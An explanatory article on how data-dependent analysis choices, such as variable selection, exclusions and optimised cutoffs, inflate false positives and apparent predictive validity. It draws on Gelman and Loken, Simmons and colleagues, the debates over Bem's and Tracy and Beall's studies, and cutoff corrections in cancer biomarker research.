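# The garden of forking paths: how choosing variables and cutoffs after seeing the data inflates apparent predictive validity

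## What does it mean to choose an analysis after seeing the data?

The garden of forking paths is a statistical problem that can affect any conclusion or predictive rule drawn from data. An analyst has to decide which variables to use, which cases to leave out and where to set cutoffs, and most analysts make some of these decisions only after looking at the data. Their choices then fit chance patterns in that data set as well as real ones, so the result looks better than it will on new cases, even if nobody cheated. The name comes from Gelman and Loken's *The garden of forking paths* (2013). Strictly, it refers to all the analyses a researcher would have run had the data come out differently, which matter even if the researcher ran only one.

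### A rule built on sixty people

In an invented example, 60 people start a training course and fill in a 12-item questionnaire. Each item is scored from 0 to 3, with high scores meaning low motivation. Six months later, 20 have quit and 40 have stayed. A modeller wants a rule that uses the answers to predict who will quit.

Suppose she first adds up all twelve items and splits the scores into two groups at a cutoff of 18, the middle of the scale. Eleven of the 20 quitters score at or above the cutoff, and so do 17 of the 40 stayers. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects, is therefore 11 out of 20, or 55 per cent. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, is 23 out of 40, or 58 per cent. Tossing a coin would give about 50 per cent for each.

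The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The standard test for this table (chi-squared) gives a p-value of 0.36, so if the questionnaire had nothing to do with quitting, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in three. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and this one is well above that.

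So she looks at the table more closely. Four items hardly differ between quitters and stayers, and when she rereads them they seem badly worded, so she drops them. A score of 10 on the remaining eight items best separates the two groups, so she moves the cutoff there. She now classifies 41 of the 60 people correctly, up from 34. Then she notices that six people skipped some questions, and she removes them. All six happen to be people she misclassified under the new rule. That leaves 41 correct out of 54 (76 per cent), with a sensitivity of 78 per cent, a specificity of 75 per cent and a p-value of about 0.0002.

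The next intake also has 60 people, of whom 20 quit. She applies the rule unchanged, and it correctly identifies 12 of the 20 quitters and 24 of the 40 stayers, which makes it right for 36 of the 60 people, or 60 per cent. Predicting that everybody would stay would have been right for 40. Predictive validity is how well a score, rule or model predicts outcomes in cases that were not used to build it, and the second intake is her only evidence of it. The gap between a model's accuracy on the data used to build it and its accuracy on new data is called its optimism, here 16 percentage points. The gap came from overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of one data set so that performance drops on new data. If the questionnaire is in fact unrelated to quitting, her p-value of 0.0002 led her to a false positive, a result declared real when there is no effect.

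### Where the choices arise

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices left open in collecting, coding and analysing data. An analysis path is one complete set of these choices, from raw data to reported result. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) listed 34 of these freedoms in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, 15 of them in the analysis, and did not think the list was complete. Nine choices cover most of what matters for a predictive rule, and the modeller faces all of them.

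| Choice point | What the modeller could decide |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Quitting within six months, quitting at any time, or failing the final exam |
| Predictors | Which of the twelve items to use, and whether to add age or previous job |
| Exclusions | Whether to drop people who skipped questions, answered too fast or joined late |
| Coding | Whether someone who switched to another course has "quit"; whether a blank answer counts as zero |
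| Transformation | Raw scores, ranks or logarithms |
| Cutoff | Any value on the scale |
| Subgroup | Everybody, only the under-30s, or only women |
| Model | A plain sum, a weighted sum, or a branching set of yes–no questions |
| Stopping point | Analysing at 60 people, or waiting for ten more if the result is not there yet |

The number of possible analyses grows quickly with each choice. Two options at each of nine points make 512 paths, and twelve questionnaire items can form 4,095 different sub-questionnaires. Wicherts and colleagues point out that even with just three experimental conditions, a researcher can compare all three, compare any two, or merge two and compare them with the third, which makes seven analyses. Even age can serve as a predictor, as a control, or as a way of dividing people into two or three groups, with cutoffs the researcher chooses.

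Custom does not settle these questions either. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, examined how researchers treated extreme reaction times in roughly 30 articles from one leading psychology journal. Some excluded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others set the cutoff at 150, 200 or 300. Cutoffs for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs is wrong in itself, so a researcher can justify whichever one helps. Wicherts (2017), in *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)*, likewise argues that many analysis decisions are defensible on their merits but risk bias when researchers make them in light of the results.

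Having even a few analyses to choose from makes a false positive much more likely. Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, imagines a study that relates one ability to four measures of another. If the two abilities are unrelated, each test has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all four do so is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent, which leaves an 18.5 per cent chance of at least one false positive. This assumes that the four tests are independent. Measures of the same ability usually overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat, while dropping outliers or splitting the sample by age raises it again.

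### Cheating, searching and looking

The modeller could have arrived at her rule in different ways, and people often call all of them p-hacking. The term usually means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. Sometimes this comes close to fraud. Three Dutch university committees investigated the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had confessed to fabricating data, and also found bad practice in studies he had not fabricated. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017) quotes one example from the committees' report. An article cited a known six-item instrument, but the data set held only four of the items. In another experiment with the same instrument, two different items were missing. The committees could see no explanation for the omissions except a wish to confirm the hypothesis.

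It is probably much more common for researchers to search for a result they believe in and not mention the searching. When a first analysis fails, few researchers abandon their hypothesis. They check whether outliers hid the effect, whether it holds in part of the sample, or whether it appears when the outcome is coded differently. Nelson and colleagues argue that this explains why nearly every published psychology study succeeded, even though the studies were too small to succeed reliably. The traditional explanation was that the failed studies sat unpublished in file drawers. Nelson and colleagues argue that the drawers contain mainly failed *analyses* of studies that did get published. They also cite a survey in which about 65 per cent of psychologists admitted to having dropped an outcome measure when reporting a study. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), which looks back on their 2011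 article, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn count themselves among the researchers who did such things. They write that everyone knew it was wrong but considered it as minor as jaywalking, until simulations showed it was closer to bank robbery.

*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) uses the term p-hacking both for researchers who search for a result deliberately and for those who deceive themselves about doing so. This makes sense statistically, because forty tries inflate a result equally whatever the motive.

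But the modeller may have run only one test, after looking at the table and seeing the quitters' scores bunch above 10 on eight of the items. If the scores had bunched above 14, she would have cut at 14 and found that just as natural. Gelman and Loken wrote their article about this case. They came to regret terms like "fishing" and "p-hacking", partly because researchers who know they ran only one analysis take them as an accusation, reject it, and conclude that the problem doesn't affect them.

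One of their examples resembles the invented one. In a 2013 study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth, Petersen and colleagues measured those views with a questionnaire scale. When they used the full scale from their Danish sample, the effect they were interested in was not significant among the Americans. They judged two of the items unreliable in an American setting and removed them, and the effect became significant. They reported all this openly, and their reasons may well have been good, but the decision to remove the items still depended on the data.

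The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Requiring researchers to report every analysis they ran would expose a search through forty cutoffs, but it would not reveal that a modeller had looked at the data before choosing the only cutoff they tested.

Publication bias and HARKing are related but separate problems. Publication bias occurs when journals or researchers keep whole studies out of print because the results are unwelcome. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting an idea that came from the data as if it had come before. Stefan and Schönbrodt distinguish it from p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps the hypothesis and adjusts the analysis until it fits, whereas someone who HARKs bases the hypothesis on the data. They admit that the distinction is not always clear. A researcher who finds an effect only among women can present it as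 support for the original idea or as a new idea about women.

### From de Groot to Borges

The worry about choosing an analysis after seeing the data is older than any of its current names. Shafer (2019), in *Significance Testing in the 19th Century*, traces both significance testing and its abuse to the decades after Laplace, and the American philosopher C. S. Peirce (1839–1914) already required scientists to state a hypothesis as a question before making the observations meant to test it. Stefan and Schönbrodt are therefore a little generous in crediting the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot with the first description of p-hacking, but his account, published in Dutch in 1956, is strikingly complete. It reached English readers only in 2014, when a group around the Amsterdam psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers published a translation, *The meaning of "significance" for different types of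 research*.

De Groot described a researcher who works through the data by "trying and selecting". Zwaan (2014) summarises the argument in *Back to the Future* by saying that such a researcher extracts what is in the data, but inevitably also what is there by chance. De Groot explained the problem with a die. If, for example, someone rolls ten times and reports only the best roll, they will have a six to show 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for a single roll.

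Warnings followed in other fields, and Nelson and colleagues list several between 1957 and 2005 that changed very little. They suspect that these critics had not shown how bad the damage was, or had not offered a practical way to prevent it. Simmons and colleagues did both in 2011, when they introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom", simulated the effect on false positives, and asked authors to disclose what they had done. They blamed the ambiguity of the decisions combined with the researcher's desire for a significant result, and explicitly said that malice was not the cause. The same three authors later coined "p-hacking", which appeared in a talk title by January 2013 and in one of their journal articles in 2014.

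Gelman and Loken took the phrase "garden of forking paths" from a 1941 story by Jorge Luis Borges about a labyrinthine novel in which every possible outcome of an event takes place. A researcher follows one path by making a series of analysis choices, each of which seems to be the only sensible one given the data. Because the researcher has only one data set, they don't see the choices they would have made with different data.

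### Exploring and testing

Researchers can still look at their data to form hypotheses. De Groot held that forming hypotheses is a free activity. *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science* (Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou, 2018) describes his view of research as a cycle in which speculation produces a hypothesis, the hypothesis yields predictions, new data test them, and the outcome informs the next round of speculation. The statistician John Tukey, a leading advocate of exploration, described its core as "a willingness to look for what can be seen, whether or not anticipated", in a 1980 passage reproduced in Healthy Algorithms' *Tukey quote I half-remembered*. Gelman and Loken say that in their own applied work, they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. Similarly, a modeller has to look at her table to discover that four of her questions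 were badly worded.

The error comes afterwards, when she scores the rule on the same people whose data suggested it. Each item's difference between quitters and stayers is partly real and partly luck. Keeping the eight items with the largest differences selects for luck as well as real differences, and the luck won't carry over to the next intake. The exclusions are the clearest case, since removing six people the rule got wrong was bound to raise the share it got right. De Groot therefore allowed significance tests during exploration, provided the researcher realises that they "do not have evidential impact". Besides producing *false positives*, the same mistake can distort an accuracy or sensitivity figure. As *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out, testing a hypothesis need not involve a statistical test.

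*Preregistration of exploratory research* (2020) criticizes many biomedical articles for claiming to have discovered and confirmed a phenomenon in the same experiment, which is impossible if they used the same data for both. Researchers can avoid this mistake by setting some data aside until the end (held-out data) or by recording their analysis plan before seeing any data (preregistration).

There is some dispute about how sharply to separate exploratory from confirmatory analysis. Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, objects to treating the two as opposites, because graphs and p-values are both ways of checking a model against data. This seems right as a point about methods, since either tool can suggest an idea or test one. But de Groot's rule still applies, because the data that suggested an idea cannot also supply independent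 evidence for it.

De Groot was sometimes stricter about exploration than his remarks on freedom suggest. An article about him in The Low Countries (2024) reports his view that exploration is virtually useless unless precise hypotheses and tests follow, and that "exploration" is too often a polite name for a botched test. A psychologist who can recruit more students can meet that standard much more easily than someone who studies wars or financial crises and cannot collect more cases. For those fields, Gelman and Loken recommend analysing all the relevant comparisons together instead of selecting one that happens to be significant.

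## How can a single analysis suffer from multiple comparisons?

A researcher who runs twenty tests on pure noise can expect about one to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. It can also arise with a single test, because a researcher who looks at the data first may in effect be picking the best of many tests without running the others.

### Four procedures

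Gelman and Loken start with four ways of testing a hypothesis. They write y for the data and T for a test statistic, a number that measures how far the data depart from what we would expect if there were no effect. They use φ (phi) for the choices that turn raw data into a test, such as which cases to exclude, how to code the answers and which groups to compare.

1. T(y) is a fixed test. The analyst has no choices to make and would calculate the same statistic whatever the data looked like.
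2. T(y; φ) is a test with preregistered choices. Other tests were possible, but the analyst settled on φ before seeing the data.
3. T(y; φ(y)) is one test whose choices depend on the data. Here φ(y) is a function, so different data could have led to different choices. The analyst runs only one test because there is only one data set.
4. T(y; φbest(y)) is fishing. The analyst runs J tests, using the choices φ₁, φ₂ and so on up to φJ, and reports the best result.

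Gelman and Loken believe researchers who say they ran only one test. Running one test rules out fishing, but it doesn't make the test as good as a preregistered one, because the researchers' choices may still have depended on the data. Gelman and Loken think those choices usually did, and they write such a test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ(y) is the set of choices that depend on it.

### Testing the men or the women

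Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a herbal drink improves memory, and the drink in fact has no effect. She gives it to half the men and half the women in her study, gives water to the rest, and plots everyone's memory scores.

If a researcher had decided beforehand to test only the men, she would have had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. Instead she looks at the plot and tests whichever sex shows the stronger difference. The two groups are independent, so the chance that neither difference is significant is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent. In the other 9.75 per cent of cases at least one difference is significant, and she finds it because she tests the stronger one. Her false positive rate is therefore nearly double the 5 per cent she thinks it is.

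In 10,000 such studies, the men's difference would be significant in about 500, the women's in about 500, and both in about 25, so about 975 studies would have a false positive. An analyst who tested both sexes and reported the better result would report a false positive in the same 975 studies. The individual p-values are also too low. If a single test chosen after seeing the data gives 0.03, the chance of getting a p-value that low by this method is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9 per cent, which is no longer significant.

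She might also have been willing to test the two sexes together, or whether the drink affected them differently. If she picks the most striking of these four comparisons, her false positive rate rises to about 13 per cent, assuming large groups of equal size. The rate is lower than 20 per cent because the comparisons overlap.

The increase depends on how closely her choice follows the result. If she sometimes misreads the plot and tests the sex with the weaker difference, the rate will be below 9.75 per cent. If she tests whichever sex had more volunteers, her choice still depends on the data, but the rate stays at 5 per cent because the number of volunteers is unrelated to the size of the difference. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), the published version of Gelman and Loken's article, describes a data-dependent test as having the same effect as deliberate fishing.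 This is true for an analyst who always spots the best comparison, but for others the rate under fishing is an upper limit.

Michael Wiebe, a doctoral student in economics, asked Gelman whether examples like this one were simply cases of running many regressions and reporting the significant ones. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman replied that he would call it "multiple potential testing" because the researcher may run only one of the possible tests.

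Another reader doubted that anyone could pick a promising test just by looking at a spreadsheet, especially without meaning to. Gelman replied with the example of a researcher who expects people with high values of x to have high values of y. As the data come in, one person has a high x and a low y. The researcher looks more closely, finds that this person also seems to have given a joke answer to another question, and excludes them. The joke answer may be a perfectly good reason for the exclusion, but the researcher might never have noticed one from someone whose data fit the theory.

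A theory that makes only rough predictions leaves more room for such choices. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who thinks that Democrats and Republicans will perform differently on a maths test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, and so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to decide what to do with independents. Many statistical hypotheses could therefore represent the same scientific hypothesis.

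### Four common liberties

Simmons and colleagues measured how much such choices can raise the rate of false positives. For each choice or combination of choices, they simulated 15,000 experiments with two conditions, 20 people in each, and no real difference between the conditions. They analysed the data as a researcher free to make those choices might, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5 per cent level.

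| Liberty taken | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Measuring two related outcomes (correlated at 0.5) and testing each one and their average | 9.5% |
| B. Testing at 20 people per condition and, if the result is not significant, adding ten more per condition and testing again | 7.7% |
| C. Testing with and without a control for gender, and testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
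| D. Running three conditions and comparing any two, or looking for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| A and B together | 14.4% |
| A, B and C together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

None of the four liberties looks serious on its own, but together they make a false positive more likely than a correct negative result, because each multiplies the number of analyses the others allow. Even at the stricter 1 per cent level, 21.5 per cent of the samples produced a significant result when all four liberties were used. Checking the results more often also increases false positives. A researcher who starts with ten people per condition, tests again after every additional person per condition, and gives up at 50 will get a false positive 22 per cent of the time.

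These simulations model fishing, because they count a sample as a false positive if *any* of the analyses gave a significant result. A researcher who picks one analysis after looking at the data would have a lower false positive rate. How much lower depends on how good they are at spotting patterns, which these simulations did not measure.

The 61 per cent applies only to studies of effects that do not exist, run by researchers who take all four liberties, so it is not the share of published findings that are false. Estimating that share would require knowing how often researchers study real effects and how many liberties they usually take. According to *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), the article shook psychology because it suggested that most published results could be false positives.

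Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show that flexible analysis can produce a statistically significant result even for an impossible effect, such as a song making people younger. They reported that, among 20 students, those who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040). The full report revealed that there had been 34 students and a third song, that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, and that they had asked the students many other questions. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

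### Arm circumference and redistribution

The Beatles experiment was a deliberate demonstration, but Gelman and Loken looked for the same flexibility in studies whose authors had made their choices in good faith. In one of these, Petersen and colleagues tested the idea that physically stronger men push harder for their own economic interests. If so, strong rich men should oppose redistributing wealth and strong poor men should favour it. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable, here strength, depends on another, here social status. Petersen and colleagues used arm circumference to stand in for strength and reported a significant interaction.

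The researchers did not find that men with bigger arms were more opposed to redistribution in general. Gelman and Loken are sure that the researchers could have explained such a finding. They also suggest that if the researchers had found no interaction with status, they might have looked for one with something else, such as having older siblings. This part of the criticism is speculative, and the theory does seem to predict an interaction with status in particular.

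The questionnaire provides firmer evidence, because Petersen and colleagues described what they did with it. The interaction was not significant among the Americans until the researchers dropped two items from the Danish scale. Those items correlated only weakly with others (between 0.11 and 0.30) and expressed support for European-style market intervention, which might well have sounded odd to Americans. For a third sample, from Argentina, the researchers noted that two of the items would form a more reliable scale than the full set.

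These reasons are sensible, but if the full scale had given a significant result in the United States, the researchers would have had much less reason to go back and examine individual items. The p-value they reported was not adjusted for that.

### Bem's precognition experiments

Bem (2011) reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, on whether future events can influence people's responses in the present. In the first, 100 participants guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or right of a screen. They guessed correctly for 53.1 per cent of erotic pictures, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance (p-value of about 0.01).

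Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues note in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* that Bem also used neutral, negative, positive, and romantic but non-erotic pictures, none of which showed any effect. They suggest that Bem might have told a different story if only the positive pictures had "worked". They also quote advice Bem had given psychologists on writing articles, which included analysing the sexes separately and going on "a fishing expedition" for anything interesting.

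Bem replied, with the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson, that his hypothesis came before the data. In a passage that Gelman and Loken quote, the three explain that earlier "presentiment" experiments had found signs of physical arousal a few seconds before people saw an erotic image, but not before a calm one. They say the first experiment was therefore about erotic pictures from the start, and included other pictures only to leave open whether people could anticipate those too. They also say there was no exploration that would call for a correction.

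Gelman and Loken accept this account of Bem's motives, but they don't think it rules out a multiple comparisons problem. If participants had done significantly *worse* than chance on erotic pictures, that would also have fitted the theory, because arousal might interfere with precognition. If men had done better with erotic pictures and women with romantic ones, this would have seemed a natural extension of known sex differences.

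How much this matters depends on what Bem would have done with other results. If he would have counted only success with erotic pictures as support, his p-value is valid. If he would have accepted success with any of the five types, the chance of at least one two-sided p-value as low as his (0.014) is about 7 per cent (1 − 0.986⁵), treating the five as independent. His fifth experiment makes it harder to believe that he would have counted only erotic pictures. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that Bem reported a significant result there for women (53.6 per cent correct) and a non-significant one for men (52.4 per cent), although he had written that earlier research showed no systematic sex differences in such abilities.

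Bem also defended his results by pointing to replications. In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson complain that critics ignored that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set. Gelman (2017) answers that these were "conceptual" replications, which test the same idea somewhat differently, and that Bem had preregistered none of them. Simmons and colleagues had already warned that a conceptual replication leaves researchers free to change their analysis decisions. Schlitz, Bem and colleagues (2021) later repeated one of Bem's precognition experiments, on reaction times, with a preregistered hypothesis. The first of their two new experiments did not support it, and they turned to exploratory analyses.

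### The exchange with Tracy and Beall

The longest argument about forking paths was over a 2013 study of shirt colour. The psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy studied 100 women online and 24 students, and reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to be wearing red or pink. After Gelman criticised the study in *Slate*, Tracy and Beall wrote a reply. Gelman (2013) published it in full, with his answer, in *Response by Jessica Tracy and Alec Beall to my critique*.

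Tracy and Beall said they had run the studies to test one specific hypothesis, which had occurred to them while working on an earlier article. They had combined red and pink because pink is light red. They had taken their definition of peak fertility, days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, from previous research before running any analyses. Where excluding certain women was debatable, they had also reported the results with those women included. They had tested other colours only to check that the effect was specific to red and pink.

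Gelman answered that a difference for red alone, for pink alone, or in only one of the two samples, given their difference in age, would have fitted their theory just as well. He even suggested that more white and grey shirts could have counted as support, because bland colours make a pink face stand out. This last example is the weakest of the four, and one of his readers thought it unfair to researchers who had clearly set out to study red.

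The following year, Tracy and Beall objected to Gelman and Loken's article, which they took to imply that they had probably analysed their results in all kinds of ways and selected the one that worked. Gelman replied that he and Loken had argued the opposite, and had said so in the title. He accepted that Tracy and Beall had run only the analyses they reported, but argued that they could have run others if their data had looked different.

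A p-value depends partly on data that did not occur. It measures how often imaginary repetitions of the study would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Calculating this requires knowing which test the researchers would have run in each repetition, so it is reasonable to consider analyses they never ran when judging their result.

The anthropologist Ed Hagen at first suspected Gelman of using a few weak studies to attack evolutionary psychology, but the example of a die helped persuade him of the statistical point. Hagen (2015) explains in *Monkey butts, menstrual cycles, sex, and the color pink* that rolling two threes in a row is suspicious if someone predicted threes, because a fair die does this only once in 36 tries (0.028). Someone who rolls first and then remarks on the two threes would have been just as struck by two fives, so the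 relevant probability is that of any matching pair, which is one in six (0.17).

In its statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association asks researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran and which ones. Gelman objects in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that readers would also need to know what the researchers would have done with other data. But the psychologist Mark Rubin questions whether a p-value has to account for tests that nobody ran, and many Bayesian statisticians think data that did not occur should not affect how we weigh evidence.

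The chance of two false positives in two independent studies is 0.05², or 0.0025. Tracy and Beall also asked, as a challenge, how much flexibility it would take to make that figure unimpressive. If each study offered five independent ways to succeed, the chance of succeeding in both would be (1 − 0.95⁵)², or about 5 per cent. Five is not many, given the choices of colour, days, exclusions and subgroups. But the calculation assumes that the researchers could choose afresh in the second study. If they were bound by their choices in the first, the chance of succeeding twice would be much lower.

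Some of Gelman's readers complained that he had no evidence that Beall and Tracy's choices depended on the data. He couldn't prove it, since nobody can observe what researchers would have done with different results. But Gelman and Loken offer some indirect evidence by comparing the shirt study with one by Durante and colleagues on fertility and voting, published in the same journal in the same year. Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest, whereas Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. If Beall and Tracy had found a lot of red shirts in the first few days of the cycle, they could have dropped those days and cited the literature to justify it.

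Tracy and Beall later ran a new study to replicate their result and did not find the effect. They then hypothesized that the effect depends on the weather, found preliminary support in their old data, and tested the idea in a new study of 209 women, which supported it. They reported all this openly and were right to test the new idea on new data, but they did look for an interaction when the simple effect failed to appear.

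A researcher could also concede the point and say that an article should report whatever the data showed. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this, but they point out that the researcher then gives up the usual argument from the p-value, that a result this extreme would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

### When the problem is small

Nearly every study involves some decisions that depend on the data, so this criticism could apply to almost any of them. The American Scientist article acknowledges this, but its targets are studies that rest a strong conclusion on a p-value while looking for small effects with small samples and imprecise measurements. Data-dependent choices do much less harm when the real effect is large, the sample is big, the measurements are precise and people don't vary much, because most reasonable analyses will then find the effect.

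A large sample does not lower the false positive rate. The analyst with the herbal drink would get a false positive 9.75 per cent of the time whether each group had 20 people or 2,000. But the false effects would be smaller in the larger groups. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so any false positive will look like a substantial effect. With 2,000 per group, 0.06 is enough, and few people would care about an effect that small.

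This also means that researchers cannot defend a small study by pointing to a large effect. Durante and colleagues reported that among women in relationships, 40 per cent supported Mitt Romney during ovulation and 23 per cent at less fertile times. Gelman and Loken find this implausible because polls show that very few people change their voting intention during a presidential campaign. The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl were more cautious when they found a large effect, that political extremists tended to see shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a new sample and a fixed analysis. According to American Scientist, the second study had a 99 per cent chance of a significant result if their first estimate was right, but the p-value was 0.59.

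## How much does picking the cutoff from the data inflate a result?

It is usually hard to say how much a data-dependent choice has inflated a result, because nobody can list everything the researchers might have done if the data had been different. Cutoffs are an exception because the possible cutoffs all lie on a single scale. Statisticians can calculate how often a search along that scale will produce a significant difference by chance, and check the answer by simulation.

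Much of this work comes from cancer research, where doctors measure a property of a tumour (a marker), divide patients into "high" and "low" groups, and compare how the groups fare. A new marker has no established cutoff between "high" and "low".

### Trying every cutoff

Many researchers choose the cutoff from the data. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, calls the usual procedure the minimum p-value method and describes it in four steps.

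1. Take each value of the marker in turn as a possible cutoff and split the patients into those above it and those below. Researchers often skip the extremes, where one group would be tiny.
2. Test each split. For survival data this normally means the log-rank test, which compares how soon deaths or relapses occur in the two groups.
3. Keep the cutoff with the smallest p-value, call it "optimal", and report that p-value.
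4. In most cases, put the resulting high/low variable into a larger model with other predictors.

In Gelman and Loken's terms, trying many cutoffs on the same data is fishing. Moving the cutoff past one patient changes only that patient's group, so neighbouring cutoffs give very similar results. Trying 50 cutoffs on a useless marker therefore produces a false positive less often than 50 independent tests would, which is 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Polley and Dignam (2021), in *Statistical Considerations in the Evaluation of Continuous Biomarkers*, simulated a marker with no connection to survival in studies of 300 patients. Trying 50 cutoffs gave a false positive 37.3 per cent of the time, and trying 300 did so 43.3 per cent of the time. These are about the rates that nine and eleven independent tests would give. The number of patients hardly affected the false positive rate.

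### Correcting the p-value

In 1982 Miller and Siegmund worked out how the best of many such splits behaves when the marker is useless. Ten years later Lausen and Schumacher generalised their result and gave a formula that turns the smallest p-value into a corrected one:

p_cor = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × log((1 − ε)² / ε²) + 4φ(z) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations that matches the smallest p-value, for example 1.96 for a p-value of 0.05. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and is unrelated to the φ that Gelman and Loken use for analysis choices. ε is the share of values excluded at each end of the scale, so ε = 0.1 means the researchers only tried cutoffs between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The logarithm is natural.

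Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, apply the formula to 109 breast cancer patients from Freiburg. The marker was the S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. They tried every cutoff between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and 10.7 per cent gave the lowest p-value, 0.007. That p-value corresponds to a z of 2.70 and a φ(z) of 0.0105. The first part of the formula is 0.0105 × 2.33 × 4.39, or 0.107, and the second part is 0.016. Adding them gives a corrected p-value of 0.123, which is at most weak evidence that the marker has prognostic value.

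The correction depends on how widely the researchers searched. For the same p-value of 0.007, the corrected value would be about 0.07 if they had tried cutoffs only in the middle half of the scale (ε = 0.25), and about 0.16 if they had tried all cutoffs except those in the top and bottom 5 per cent. Readers need to know this range to correct a published p-value, but many articles do not give it.

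With ε = 0.1, a smallest p-value of 0.05 corrects to about 0.49, so a researcher who searches this range for a cutoff on a useless marker has roughly an even chance of finding a "significant" one. The smallest p-value has to be about 0.002 to correct to 0.05. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and simulations with realistic numbers of patients give false positive rates closer to 40 per cent than 50.

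Holländer and colleagues also checked the correction on the Freiburg data. They randomly shuffled the S-phase values among the patients 100 times, which removed any real connection with survival, and searched for the best cutoff each time. The smallest p-value was below 0.05 in 44 of the shuffled data sets, while the corrected p-value was below 0.05 in five, the number expected by chance.

Altman looked quickly through a few issues of the *British Journal of Cancer* and found three studies that had picked their cutoffs from the data, or probably had. One, by Dettmar and colleagues, reported p-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two breast cancer markers, which rise to 0.29 and 0.06 after correction. Another reported a p-value below 0.001 for a melanoma marker, which remains significant after correction, at below 0.025.

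Dettmar and colleagues also took the fourth step, putting both markers into a model with established predictors. S-phase fraction was the only significant variable, and they concluded that it was the strongest predictor. But the comparison was unfair because they had fitted the new markers' cutoffs to these patients' survival. Correcting the p-value at step 3 does not remove this bias.

This still happens with newer markers. An earlier study linked the gene TMEM164 to survival in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, by splitting patients from one database at an unstated threshold. In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for the best cutoff in three other groups of patients.

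| Patients | Hazard ratio, high against low | Smallest p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 1.83 | 0.0041 | 0.094 |
| 73 | 1.79 | 0.0295 | 0.498 |
| 153 | 0.71 | 0.0825 | 0.700 |

A hazard ratio compares the risk of dying at any given time between two groups, here patients with high and low activity of the gene. High activity seemed to raise that risk by 83 per cent in the first data set and to lower it in the largest. A researcher who had only the first data set, and did not correct for the search for a cutoff, could have published the increase as a discovery. When Donnini and colleagues used the gene's activity as a continuous measure, with no cutoff, they found no significant association in any of the three data sets.

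Searching for a cutoff inflates results even more when researchers also have many markers to choose from. Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, reviewed 15 studies that tried to predict cancer outcomes from the texture of tumours in scans. The average study had 44 patients and tested 38 hypotheses. In eight of the studies, researchers had searched for the best cutoff and not validated their results, and none of these eight kept a significant result after correction for the cutoff search and the number of hypotheses. Chalkidou and colleagues then tried to predict the survival times of 21 patients from one of these studies using 100 columns of random numbers, and ten per cent of the columns were significant predictors.

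The correction is easy to automate, so the difficulty of the mathematics doesn't excuse researchers who use the minimum p-value method without it. *PrognoScan*, a database for checking whether a gene's activity predicts survival, searches for the best cutoff and then applies Lausen and Schumacher's formula with ε = 0.1.

### The size of the effect

Correcting the p-value still leaves the estimated effect too large. In the Freiburg data, patients above the cutoff appeared to have 2.37 times the risk of a relapse, another cancer or death at any given time. The ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.27 to 4.43, seems to rule out a ratio of 1 (no effect). Holländer and colleagues reduced the estimate to 2.10 with a standard formula for shrinking overestimates. They also recalculated the interval by repeating the whole cutoff search on random resamples of the patients (bootstrapping). The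 new interval ran from 0.74 to 5.97, so the data were compatible with a large harmful effect, no effect or a modest protective one.

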